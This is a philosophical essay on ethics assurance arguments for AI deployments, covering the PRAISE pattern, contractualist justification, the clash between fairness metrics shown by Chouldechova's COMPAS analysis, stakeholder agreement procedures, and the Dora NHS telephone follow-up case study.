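Premises 3 and 4 are good reasons for *organising* an argument around the principles, because they suggest that a team would overlook few common concerns and would understand the headings. Kaas and colleagues describe the module in these more modest terms, as the rationale for structuring the argument according to the principles. This rationale doesn't establish that the principles are morally sound, and the only positive evidence for that is the endorsement in premises 1 and 2.

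Endorsement can be evidence for a moral claim, because an answer is more likely to be right if many people with good judgement reach it separately. How much more likely depends on who they are. In *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, Welch describes a rule from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, under which a claim is normally as plausible as its most reliable source. If three sources with reliability scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 support a claim, its plausibility is 0.7. By this rule, 80 declarations support a claim no more than the most reliable one does alone, and somebody would have to explain why that one deserves trust.

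The rule is too severe for independent witnesses, since three strangers who separately saw a taxi run a red light are surely better evidence than one. But organisations that published principles on the same subject within about five years could easily have read and copied one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. They also differ considerably over what the shared values mean and how to apply them.

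The evidence from endorsement also supports a larger role for two values than Porter and colleagues give them. Their own list of widely endorsed values includes responsibility, which they leave out of the pattern, and transparency, which they give only a supporting role. Both decisions are defensible, but they depend on judgements about method and the purpose of transparency that can't be made by counting endorsements.

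The conclusion holds if "plausible" is meant in a modest sense, because few people would object to a team asking who benefits from a system, who might suffer, whether people keep control of their lives and whether the overall arrangement is fair.

None of this supports HC1. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on welfare, could accept all five principles as useful rules of thumb and approve of the robo-taxis even if the drivers had a reasonable objection.

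Kaas and colleagues justify the definition by a commitment to equal respect for everyone the system affects. The University of York still gives much the same reason on its web page about PRAISE. It is a good start, but many utilitarians would say that they show equal respect by counting everybody's welfare equally. To reach HC1, the York group needs a further premise, perhaps that respecting people means being able to justify a decision to each of them, not only to all of them added together. They could put it in a second confidence argument, attached to HC1. The premise would not persuade every utilitarian, but those who disagreed could identify the claim they reject.

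### From a fair distribution to no reasonable objection

Even with HC1 in place, PRAISE needs one more moral premise. The top of the argument has this form:

1. The distribution of benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable constraints is equitable (JG1).
2. If that distribution is equitable, no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.
3. If no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision, the use of the system is ethically acceptable (HC1).
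4. So the use of the system is ethically acceptable (HG1).

Porter and colleagues explain the second premise in their text as the idea behind the structure, but the pattern does not include it as a goal. The strategy beneath HG1 is to show that the team has put the principles into practice, with justice taking priority. A strategy is supposed to explain a step in the reasoning, so this one comes close to what GSN guidance calls load-bearing. The argument depends heavily on this step, but the pattern has no element in which a team can defend it.

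The premise looks doubtful under the moral theory that inspired it, T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Porter and colleagues keep Scanlon's account of what makes a rejection reasonable but change several other parts of the theory.

In Scanlon's theory, objections belong to individuals. In one example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for very many viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him, because no single viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as his, and the viewers can't add their small objections together.

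PRAISE compares groups, which can hide an individual like the technician. The triage tool might shorten the wait for most older patients while a few with unusual heart attacks wait dangerously long. A matrix with one row for "older patients" would show a benefit and a small risk, and the distribution might look equitable. One of those few patients could still ask why her danger should count for less because others her age got treatment sooner.

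A defender of PRAISE could fairly answer that the team should divide the row. Scanlon considers the reasons people have because they are in a certain kind of position, so he doesn't require anyone to know each person's private circumstances. "Older patients with unusual symptoms" is such a position. JG4, the goal that a system should not entrench existing inequalities, already encourages a team to look for subgroups, such as disabled passengers who cannot use the taxis. So the team can fix the problem with using groups if it defines them by what could happen to people, and not just by their age or their role as customers.

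Even with smaller groups, the team would still have to decide how to weigh a risk. On the earlier figures, each urgent patient has up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of a harmful delay, and about five patients a year suffer one. Contractualist philosophers disagree about whether a patient's objection should reflect the small chance beforehand or the full harm afterwards. Under PRAISE, the team considers both likelihood and severity but has no rule for combining them. How the team combines them could determine whether the hospital may use the tool.

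People can also have objections that aren't about distribution at all. Suppose the robo-taxi company shares benefits and risks equitably, but the city could have achieved the same benefits with more night buses and no cameras. Pedestrians could reasonably ask why they should put up with the cameras. Whether an objection is reasonable often depends on the alternatives, and PRAISE has no goal that compares the system with other ways of meeting the same need. (The team may propose changes to a system at several points, which helps if the best alternative is a better version of the same taxi.)

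A moral claim might also be supported by the procedure used to reach it. Porter and colleagues say that people could reasonably reject a decision that more powerful parties had dominated to their disadvantage. They recommend involving an independent person, such as an ethicist, to help prevent this, but the recommendation appears in the text, and no goal requires the team to show that it followed the advice.

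HC1 concerns the decision to deploy one system in one place, whereas Scanlon assesses principles by asking what would happen if everybody could rely on the same permission. A pedestrian may have little reason to object to one taxi company's cameras, but much more reason to object to a principle that lets every taxi, delivery robot and shop record her on the same terms. Separate PRAISE cases could each succeed without anyone considering how much recording they allow in total.

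Porter and colleagues could reply that the justice argument contains more than equity. It also includes the claims that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and imposes no undue constraints. That reply helps, but it depends heavily on words that the pattern leaves undefined. If a harm counts as "unjustified" whenever anyone could reasonably object to it, the team has to settle what people could reasonably reject before it can finish the argument that is supposed to settle that question. If the word has a narrower meaning, it may not cover the objections about alternatives and procedure.

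A simple repair would be to add a goal beside JG1, such as "No affected person has a reasonable objection on grounds other than distribution." The team could support it with a record of the objections people raised, its answers to them, and any changes it made. This would not prove that no other objection exists, just as a hazard analysis cannot prove that engineers have thought of every hazard. But a reviewer who found a missing objection would know where in the argument it belongs.

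### Where support could stop

A team that has turned its moral premises into explicit claims still needs a final source of support for each line of argument. The four most likely sources are the law, the agreement of the people affected, philosophical argument and coherence with other moral judgements.

A hospital could end its justification with the law against discrimination. This would show that a public authority had already ruled out certain ways of treating patients, in a rule anyone could look up. A reviewer could respond that the law doesn't cover the group in question, that legislators never considered this kind of system, or that the law is itself unjust. PRAISE faces a more basic difficulty, because Kaas and colleagues treat current regulation and standards as a minimum and the pattern as a more ambitious threshold. Complying with the law therefore cannot be enough for HG1, although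 it may be enough for a narrower claim lower in the argument.

**Actual agreement.** Suppose that representatives of older patients study the triage tool and accept it. The record of their decision shows what they accepted and what they knew at the time. It doesn't directly show that HC1 holds, because people may accept a bad arrangement when they have no better option. But their agreement can be quite strong evidence for HC1. If the people with most to lose have had the time, information and power to object, and find no objection worth pressing, there may well be no such objection.

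How well patient feedback supports a moral claim depends largely on who took part. Kaas and colleagues report that 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked how willing they were to recommend Dora. This is useful evidence that these patients found the calls acceptable. But some people cannot use Dora, for example because they have a cognitive impairment or don't speak English, and they could have objections that satisfied users would not think of. A reviewer should ask who was absent and whether those present could have changed anything. Patients can also approve of a convenient telephone call without agreeing that the whole arrangement is fair.

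**Philosophical argument.** A premise such as HC1 is so general that a survey would not help much. A team could instead cite a developed theory. This would show that the premise fits into a larger account and that its defenders have considered the obvious objections, but not that the theory is true. A reviewer could offer a rival theory or a counterexample, or object that the team had misapplied the theory it cited, as with the step from equity to reasonable rejection. A reference to Scanlon's book in a GSN solution would look like a reference to a test report, but a reviewer could not check the book's argument by repeating a test.

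A team can reduce its dependence on one theory by looking for conclusions that several theories support. Suppose an extra check by a nurse would catch nearly all of the triage tool's dangerous errors with little added time or expense. A utilitarian would want the check because it prevents a lot of harm with little burden. A contractualist would want it because the patients at risk have a much stronger complaint than anyone who has to wait a minute longer. The hospital can then defend the claim that it ought to add the check without deciding which theory is right. This won't work for every claim, but teams probably need to settle fundamental disputes less often than the regress suggests.

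The last option is to appeal to coherence, which means giving up the search for a final premise and asking whether the team's judgements and principles support one another. PRAISE ends its justice argument in roughly this way, with a group procedure based on reflective equilibrium. If the procedure succeeded, it would show that the participants' view of the taxis was consistent with their other considered views. A reviewer could challenge that result with a new case, such as a delivery service the participants had condemned for imposing the same risks, or point out that a group of similar people can be consistent and still share a prejudice.

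Coherence fits awkwardly into GSN, where support runs in one direction, from evidence up to the top-level goal. If a principle about fairness supports a judgement about the taxi drivers, and that judgement is also part of the reason for accepting the principle, the diagram cannot easily show both. The team would have to describe the deliberation in a document and cite it as a solution. That is acceptable if the document includes the reasons and disagreements, because a reviewer could not assess the deliberation from a report that the group reached consensus.

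These endings suit different claims. HC1 needs philosophical argument because it is partly meant to decide when actual agreement counts. A claim about how much surveillance pedestrians should accept needs the pedestrians' agreement, whatever theory the team prefers. As a rough rule, a moral argument can stop at a premise that the people with the strongest objection to the system would accept. If the taxi drivers agree that a group which loses its livelihood deserves compensation, the company can argue about whether the compensation is adequate without first deriving that premise from a theory. If no such premise is available, the team should leave the goal with a hollow diamond under it and state what people disagree about.

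### Unargued premises in safety cases

Defenders of ethics assurance can reply that critics hold moral claims to an unusual standard. Safety cases also rest on premises nobody has argued for. The hospital assumes that future patients will resemble past ones, and it uses statistical methods without defending them from first principles. Some of these unargued premises are moral, as J1 was.

Engineers do not always agree about the factual part either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a developer's probability estimates may depend on subjective judgement or hidden reasoning, which makes it hard for outsiders to have much confidence in the result. It proposes replacing the experts in the Delphi method with large language models, which make estimates separately and revise them after seeing how the others answered. This might make the judgements easier to reproduce,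 but several models could reliably make the same mistake.

The reply works well against anyone who would exclude moral claims simply because nobody can prove them, since that standard would also exclude much of safety engineering. Safety engineers also sometimes argue openly about acceptability. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) has a chapter on balancing risk against benefit, which covers when a case needs such an argument and how to structure one.

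It works less well as a defence of leaving "undue" or HC1 without support. If safety cases rely on unargued moral premises, that is a reason to improve safety cases. The two kinds of premise also differ in how mistakes come to light. If the hospital is wrong about its future patients, people on both sides of the argument will eventually see the mistake in the error rate, but if it is wrong about fairness, its records may look exactly as it expected, and informed people may go on disagreeing for decades. Moral premises can still be tested, for example by a new objection or a case that the premise handles badly, but someone has to look for those tests.

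Authors have little incentive to do so, because they choose where their own argument stops. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current safety practice, and recommends looking for ways a system may *not* be safe. The same process could help with moral claims. Before the robo-taxi company writes anything under "equitable", it could ask the drivers for their strongest objection and enter it in the diagram as a counter-claim. The company would then have to find a premise that answers the drivers, which is harder than finding one its own staff already believe.

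## Whether conflicts between principles can be settled inside the argument

A robo-taxi company could have good evidence for each of its moral claims and still not know whether to launch. Extra cameras would protect pedestrians but also record them. A bigger fleet would serve more passengers but put more taxi drivers out of work. In PRAISE, the team addresses these conflicts in the second half of the justice argument, where it compares benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy across all the affected groups.

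Porter and colleagues divide this comparison into three steps. The team removes unacceptable combinations of roles (JG3), checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities (JG4), and then seeks agreement on the distribution that remains (JG5). JG3 comes closest to settling a conflict inside the argument because it has rules that a system can fail, while at JG5 the argument mostly records what a group decided.

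### Unacceptable combinations of roles

The rules in JG3 forbid leaving any group with only risk, require compensation where risk brings little benefit, and protect autonomy. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) starts from slightly different roles, sorting people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who make the decision. Someone can have several roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that seem ethically problematic. An obvious example would be a factory owner who makes the decision and receives the profit while the neighbours bear the risk.

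Porter and colleagues keep the first two roles but replace the decision-maker with people whose autonomy the system constrains. This helps them include a pedestrian who cannot avoid the cameras, but it leaves the PRAISE matrices without a column for who decides. An analyst using Hansson's scheme would notice that the taxi operator and the city council benefit from the service and also control whether it goes ahead, while the human taxi drivers do neither.

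To illustrate what JG3 can do, suppose a team scores the taxi service from 0 to 10 for benefit and risk before anyone has offered the drivers compensation.

| Group | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Residents | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Taxi drivers | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | +3 |

JG3 fails because the drivers bear risk and get nothing, although a team that looked only at the total would approve the service. Making the taxis more convenient could raise the total, but it would not help the drivers.

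A common problem with adding benefits and risks across people is that a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. Hansson (2004) makes this point in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population exceed its total risk to health. The people who live beside it bear all of that risk but get only a small share of the benefits.

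When a system fails JG3, the team can change its design, its intended use or the place where it operates. Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would not be ethically acceptable if no change removes the problem. But the rules are easier to satisfy than they seem. Suppose the company offers each driver a one-day training course, worth 1 point. The drivers no longer bear only risk, although they are hardly better off. The second rule should then require more compensation, which Porter and colleagues say has to be "meaningful", but the rules do not specify how much is enough.

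Under JG4, the team considers inequalities that existed before the system was introduced. In the table, residents as a whole gain slightly, but Porter and colleagues suggest that the service could force low-income residents to go further to find affordable travel. The team would have to consider those residents separately and perhaps change the service, even if that made it less convenient for passengers.

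Reducing one inequality may deepen another. Taxis with wheelchair ramps might give disabled passengers much better transport but cost more to run, which would raise fares and exclude more people on low incomes. JG4 includes both effects in the argument but provides no way to choose between them.

### Why the total was doubtful anyway

Adding the scores assumes that a point of benefit to a passenger is worth as much as a point of risk to a driver. That is hard to justify when the 8 stands for easier journeys and the 5 for the possible loss of a livelihood. Kaas and colleagues call this problem *incommensurability*, meaning that people cannot rank the things on a common numerical scale such as money or quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. It arises even between two benefits, such as a patient's physical health and a clinician's professional competence. Kaas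 and colleagues leave the problem for future work, but say that everyone affected should help decide how to make such comparisons.

The total can also depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the team knows only the order of the scores: the passengers' benefit is the largest, followed by the drivers' risk, the residents' benefit and the two small risks. The team could replace 8, 5, 2 and 1 with 8, 7, 4 and 3 without changing that order. The benefits would then add up to 12 and the risks to 13, so the total would change from positive to −1 even though the team had learned nothing new about the taxis.

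JG3 gives the same answer with either set of scores, because the drivers' benefit is still zero. Its first rule needs much less information than a sum does, which is a good reason to apply it first.

Incommensurable things can still be compared. Most people would agree, without needing a unit of measurement, that losing a career is worse than waiting two minutes longer for a taxi. Regulators also have to compare safety with money when they apply the ALARP test. A team can therefore write its comparison as a goal, such as "The drivers' loss matters more than shorter journeys, however many passengers gain", and give its reasons. A reviewer who thought a million shorter journeys could outweigh one lost job would then know which claim to dispute.

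Measuring the options in a common unit would not necessarily settle the matter either, because people can still disagree about whether the totals should decide it. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas, so minimising expected deaths would mean sending him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do this because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

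### Conflict under a single principle

A team using TEA could build a case for fairness alone and avoid comparing fairness with privacy or safety, but the team could still face a conflict between two reasonable ideas of fairness.

Suppose a court uses software to predict which convicted defendants will reoffend, and adds ten months to the sentence of anyone it labels high-risk. The fairness case might include these two claims about defendants in groups A and B:

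- **Equal reliability:** "A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups."
- **Equal error rates:** "People who would not reoffend are equally likely to get the label in both groups, and so are people who would."

Both sound like things a fair tool should achieve. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they conflict, using an equation that holds for each group:

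FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The terms have the following meanings:

- **p, the base rate,** is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV, the positive predictive value,** is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- **TPR, the true positive rate,** is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.
- **FPR, the false positive rate,** is the share of people who do *not* reoffend but get the label anyway.

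The equation follows from counting people. In an example with 1,000 defendants in each group, PPV and TPR are 0.8 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (TPR = 0.8) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk (PPV = 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
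| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get it. Each label adds ten months, so people in group A who would not reoffend serve 1.5 months longer on average than their counterparts in group B.

The developers could keep PPV at 0.8 and lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05, but only if its true positive rate fell to 0.2. The tool would then identify 100 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, compared with 160 of the 200 in group B, so the error rates would still be unequal. More accurate predictions can narrow the gap, but the two claims cannot both be true as long as the base rates differ and the tool sometimes labels people wrongly.

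This conflict lay behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. In the Broward County, Florida, data that Chouldechova studied, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With reoffending rates that far apart, equally reliable scores could not avoid some imbalance in error rates.

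*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that which claim the team should give up depends on how the system is used. If a high-risk label leads to detention, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates may matter most. For a screening test that only leads to a second check, missing the same share of cases in each group may matter more. A doctor who reads a clinical score mainly needs the same score to mean the same risk for every patient.

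Some researchers deny that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that such inequality is not evidence that one group faces a systematically higher risk of error, because differences in base rates can produce it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that making predictions *worse* can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate. The people detained as a result would be unlucky rather than the riskiest members of the group.

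Equalising false positive rates can also harm people. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the rates are 26.7 per cent in one group and 9.3 per cent in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold for a high-risk label raises its rate to 26.9 per cent. The tool then wrongly labels many more people in the second group, and nobody in the first group is better off. By Chouldechova's equation, the label's reliability in the second group also falls, from about 69 to about 54 per cent.

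These are good objections to treating equal false positive rates as a general test of fairness, but they do not show that a defendant in group A has no complaint about the extra months. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help. If the label brought job training instead of a longer sentence, a false positive would often benefit the person who got it, and each group might want to make the argument the other had made about sentencing.

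The team should write its choice as a goal, such as "Equal reliability is the right standard for this use", and support it with reasons. It should also show the false positive rates that follow from the choice. If the team only reports equal reliability as evidence of fairness, it makes a moral decision without recording it, and a reviewer may not realise there was another option.

### How PRAISE seeks agreement

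JG5 deals with the conflicts that remain after the first two steps. A team from several disciplines considers the three matrices together with the affected groups or representatives those groups trust. They move back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles and practical facts about technology, money and law. At each stage they can propose changes that would make the distribution more acceptable. The procedure ends when everyone can endorse the distribution without an "unpalatable" compromise or further adjustment.

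Porter and colleagues imagine a conditional agreement on the robo-taxis. The council would publish air quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed limit. The company and the council would guarantee passengers' privacy, and the streets would be adapted for vulnerable pedestrians. Taxi drivers would get adequate compensation, perhaps through retraining or new jobs. A team that reached such an agreement should add the conditions to the argument as goals. If the retraining never happened, the drivers' earlier agreement would no longer support the claim that the distribution is equitable.

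The procedure takes the name "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the method to justify principles of justice. Someone following his method might start with a firm judgement, such as that slavery is wrong, and test a general principle against it. If the two conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her judgements and principles fit together. She has no deadline and doesn't need anyone else to agree with her.

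In PRAISE, a group with competing interests has to reach a decision about one service, and it has the advantage of being able to change the service as well as its beliefs. If pedestrians object to the cameras because the company stores pictures of their faces, the company could delete the pictures immediately, which might end the dispute without anyone changing their mind about privacy.

It also makes the result more like a negotiated deal. The taxi drivers might accept a modest retraining scheme because they expect to lose their jobs anyway, while still believing the company owes them more. Their acceptance could be a good reason to go ahead but would not show that anyone's principles and judgements cohere. Porter and colleagues' phrase "unpalatable compromises" makes this harder to detect, because people with low expectations may find a poor offer palatable.

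Porter and colleagues try to steer the group away from ordinary bargaining. Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose without knowing their own position in society, is one way to do this. A participant who did not know whether she was a passenger or a taxi driver would have a reason to care about both. Porter and colleagues prefer Scanlon's approach, in which people share the aim of reaching a conclusion they can justify to one another. Both ideas involve a fiction, since real people know who they are and do not always act from moral motives. But Porter and colleagues think it is more practical to hold people to a shared aim than to expect them to reason as if they did not know their own position. Kaas and colleagues make the same choice for similar reasons, though they say later versions might change it.

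That seems right for a meeting. The chair can ask a company representative how he would justify an offer to the drivers, and everyone can judge his answer. It would be much harder to tell whether he had stopped thinking about his company's profits.

The veil would not guarantee agreement either. Hansson points out that people in Rawls's hypothetical situation need not share a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In the invented taxi example, someone who trusted the scores and thought she had an equal chance of belonging to each group would expect an average gain of 1 point and might accept the service. A more cautious person would look at the worst position, which is −5 with the taxis and 0 without them, and refuse.

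### When people do not agree

Porter and colleagues say what should happen if a system fails JG3, but give no similar rule for JG5. The drivers might still reject the company's best offer after months of discussion. Each side could even have reached its own reflective equilibrium, with beliefs that fit together but differ from the other side's.

On a strict reading, JG5 would then lack support, and so would the claim that using the taxis is ethically acceptable. That reading would effectively give every participant a veto. Hansson warns that a general requirement of actual consent would create a "society of stalemates", in which you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. If the taxis would prevent injuries, the people injured without them also have a reason to object to delaying their use.

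A majority vote would avoid the stalemate but could easily sacrifice the drivers' interests, since passengers far outnumber them. The company could decide, but it has an interest in the result. A public body, such as the city council, might be a better fallback. It would decide whether the remaining objection is reasonable and publish its reasons. The council would not be neutral if the taxis saved it money, so someone else might have to review its decision. This arrangement would resemble the external authority that some critics prefer, except that it would judge a moral argument and not just set a limit on risk.

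The fallback affects how much power people have in the discussion. If the company may launch whenever talks fail, it can make a poor offer and wait. If failed talks block the launch, a small group can demand a great deal in return for agreeing. The drivers would have the same arguments in both cases but very different chances of getting compensation, so the team should choose the fallback and record it before the discussion starts.

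Powerful participants may also reject every distribution that does not put their own interests first. Porter and colleagues recommend adequate representation of the most vulnerable groups who bear risks, as well as an independent person in the room. Representation may not help much if the representatives have no influence. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, say that Hansson's approach draws attention to both whether people accept a risk and how much influence they have. The last step of his method also includes an analysis of power. PRAISE could add a similar analysis to JG5 with a goal such as "No group could impose its preferred result on the others", supported by a record of who set the agenda, who paid for the process and which objections led to changes.

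### Who counts as affected

None of these steps can protect a group that the team leaves out. PRAISE lists the groups who benefit and bear risk in context elements, so no argument supports the choice of groups. If the invented table left out the taxi drivers, it would show two groups, both better off, and JG3 would succeed.

Porter and colleagues leave open whether the list should include supply-chain workers, such as miners and image labellers, and future generations. For practical reasons, Kaas and colleagues considered four groups in the Dora study and left environmental damage for later work.

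If the argument includes everyone, the first rule of JG3, read literally, could make the whole service unacceptable. Miners and image labellers earn wages, even if they are too low, but someone born in 50 years may bear a tiny environmental risk from the manufacture of the taxis and never benefit from them. Almost any manufactured product could fail in the same way, so the team has a strong incentive to leave future people out.

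Including only groups with a measurable harm would exclude too many people, because some harms are too small to detect. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. It causes five extra cases, but a study could not distinguish the increase from random variation. Pollution from making or running the taxis could also harm people whom no study would identify.

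A more workable test would include a group if the decision could make a serious difference to it, or if the company could substantially reduce the harm to it at a reasonable cost. The company's choice of supplier may matter a lot to the people who label its images, even if its order for minerals hardly affects a large mine. Because "serious" and "reasonable" are value judgments, the team should turn the boundary into a goal, such as "No group with a serious stake is missing from the matrices", and list the groups it excluded and why.

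Future people pose a further difficulty because they cannot attend a meeting or reject an offer. Somebody would have to represent them, and nobody can ask them whether they were represented well. The team can at least avoid counting their absence as agreement.

### What a recorded disagreement is good for

A defender of PRAISE can reasonably say that an argument can be useful without settling every conflict. Suppose the drivers want two years' income and the company offers six months of retraining. The team could enter the drivers' objection as a counter-claim beside JG5, along with the company's reply and each side's evidence. A city council reading the case would learn that the drivers accept automation in principle but dispute the compensation. It could then make a larger payment a condition of the licence, which it would not know to do from a total score of +3 or a report that "stakeholders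 were consulted".

The record could also be useful after the launch. If the company had argued that retrained drivers would soon find work, but most were unemployed a year later, a reviewer could go straight to the failed claim and reopen the question of compensation.

For this to work, the drivers should check that the record states their objection fairly, and the company should not claim that using the taxis is ethically acceptable while a reasonable objection remains unanswered. The company could make a narrower claim, for example that the council approved the service after hearing the drivers' case, and cite the council's published reasons. The drivers could then challenge those reasons.

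## Whether explicit moral claims change what teams find and decide

Writing an ethics assurance case takes a lot of a team's time. If the aim is to improve the team's own thinking, that time is well spent only if the people who write the case notice problems they would otherwise have missed or make different decisions. If a robo-taxi company would have launched the same service on the same terms without the case, its argument might still inform the city council, but the moral claims would have changed nothing inside the company.

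Much of the evidence comes from the people who designed the two methods. York researchers tried PRAISE on Dora, and the Turing Institute ran workshops in which people discussed TEA or built small cases with it. Some of the results are encouraging, but neither group compared a team that used an ethics argument with a similar team that did not.

### The Dora case study

Dora is software that telephones patients after routine treatment to talk about their recovery. It turns the patient's speech into text, classifies what the patient has said and selects a reply. It is meant to replace routine calls by clinicians and identify the patients who still need to speak to one. When Kaas and colleagues published their study in 2023, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora, and it was most often used after cataract surgery.

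The team worked through PRAISE in four workshops, using the pattern's goals to structure the discussion. The participants were the paper's six authors, three from York and three from Ufonia, which makes Dora. Two other people contributed early on. Patient representatives and outside clinicians had not yet taken part. Kaas and colleagues called their results interim and planned to invite both groups, along with managers and regulators.

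Some of the claims had good evidence. In one study, an ophthalmologist assessed the same patients as Dora without knowing its recommendations. Dora identified 94 per cent of the patients who needed further attention (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86 per cent of those who did not (its specificity). The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 85 to 98 per cent, so Dora might miss 2 to 15 of every 100 patients who need further attention.

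In a separate review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. That is 60 per cent of completed calls but only 44 per cent of all calls. The 273 uncompleted calls matter for a justice argument, because people who do not answer or who hang up may differ from those who stay on the line.

The table shows how far the evidence took some of the main claims.

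| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients find the calls convenient. | 56 per cent of surveyed patients scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for willingness to recommend Dora. | Well supported |
| Hospitals save money. | An economic analysis estimated savings of about £2,550, comparing 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones. | Supported on a small scale |
| Ufonia and the hospitals control the physical risks to patients. | Ufonia's analysis of possible failures, and compliance with NHS safety standards | Supported, partly by the developer's own work |
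| Clinicians gain time for skilled work and suffer less burnout. | No direct evidence, and much depends on the workplace | Stalled |
| Hospitals have controlled the risks to clinicians' well-being. | Mixed research on health technology and burnout | Stalled |
| Dora does not unduly constrain clinicians. | A comparison with normal NHS practice | Open |

The team got stuck on the claims about clinicians because the same fact could count for or against Dora. If Dora takes over the routine calls, clinicians may have more time for interesting work. But they may also see only difficult cases and burn out faster, and trainees may lose the practice they get from routine calls. A hospital could also fill the time saved with more appointments. The team first assumed that less routine work would be good for clinicians, but came to doubt this in the workshops.

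The claims about autonomy stalled for a different reason. The team knew roughly how much control clinicians had. Clinicians could intervene before Dora received a list of patients, but had much less control once the calls had begun. Giving them more would remove part of the system's advantage, which is that it can call all 80 patients on a clinic list at once. More data about the calls would not have settled whether this constraint on clinicians was "undue", and the team left the question for later workshops.

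Kaas and colleagues concluded that frontline clinicians might bear a disproportionate share of the risk, because the benefits to them were uncertain, they had little say in whether to use Dora, and it was unclear who would be liable if they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored its recommendation.

### What the team proposed

In the last stage of the justice argument, the participants suggested changes that might make the distribution fairer. Patients could choose a human caller or get a telephone number for concerns. Hospitals could make clear who is responsible for what, and give clinicians support and chances to develop their skills. Hospitals and the developer could also reinvest some of their savings and profits in staff and infrastructure, and press for clearer laws.

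Some of these are practical. Ufonia and a hospital could provide a telephone number fairly quickly, which would help patients who had not managed to explain a symptom to Dora. Changing the law is much harder, and neither can do it alone. Offering a human caller would reduce the savings if many patients chose one, so somebody would have to pay for the fairer arrangement.

Kaas and colleagues do not report that Ufonia or any hospital carried out these proposals. Twelve trusts had already commissioned Dora, so the workshops could not have affected those decisions. They could still affect how hospitals use Dora, which is a reasonable purpose for an ethics case but a different one from deciding whether to deploy a system at all.

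### Did PRAISE produce the finding about clinicians?

Kaas and colleagues think the framework brought out issues that people might otherwise have overlooked, with clinicians' autonomy as their main example. The structure could well have had this effect, because the team had to consider clinicians separately from hospitals, ask what clinicians gained as well as what they risked, and then check whether they could consent or intervene. An overall assessment of benefits to "the NHS" might have combined the hospital's savings with the clinician's legal risk.

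Another plausible explanation is that the part of the finding about clinicians' liability came more from the participants than from the PRAISE template, which has no goal about responsibility. Two of the participants, Porter and Habli, had already written about accountability for medical AI. They also co-wrote a paper, cited by Kaas and colleagues, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A group that included them would probably have raised clinicians' liability whatever method it used.

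*Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, the proposal for a clinical study of Dora, gives a rough idea of how researchers might evaluate the system without PRAISE. The study's stated purpose was to assess safety, feasibility, usability, acceptability, satisfaction, appropriateness and cost-effectiveness. Researchers could easily assess all of these without asking whether an individual doctor could refuse to use Dora. This is only slight evidence in PRAISE's favour, because a clinical study has a different purpose from an ethics workshop. A fair comparison would give the same task to teams with and without PRAISE.

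Kaas and colleagues also suggested that their findings could help developers decide what to evaluate next, which later research could bear out. If the workshops had influenced research on Dora, we would expect studies of clinicians' workload, training or liability. The later clinical work has concentrated on other questions. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* describes a trial of a Dutch version of Dora. One week after surgery, it accurately identified 36 patients, or 41.4 per cent, as having no clinical concerns, so they might not need a call from a clinician. The paper also reports an average saving in staff costs of US$47.78 per patient in Britain.

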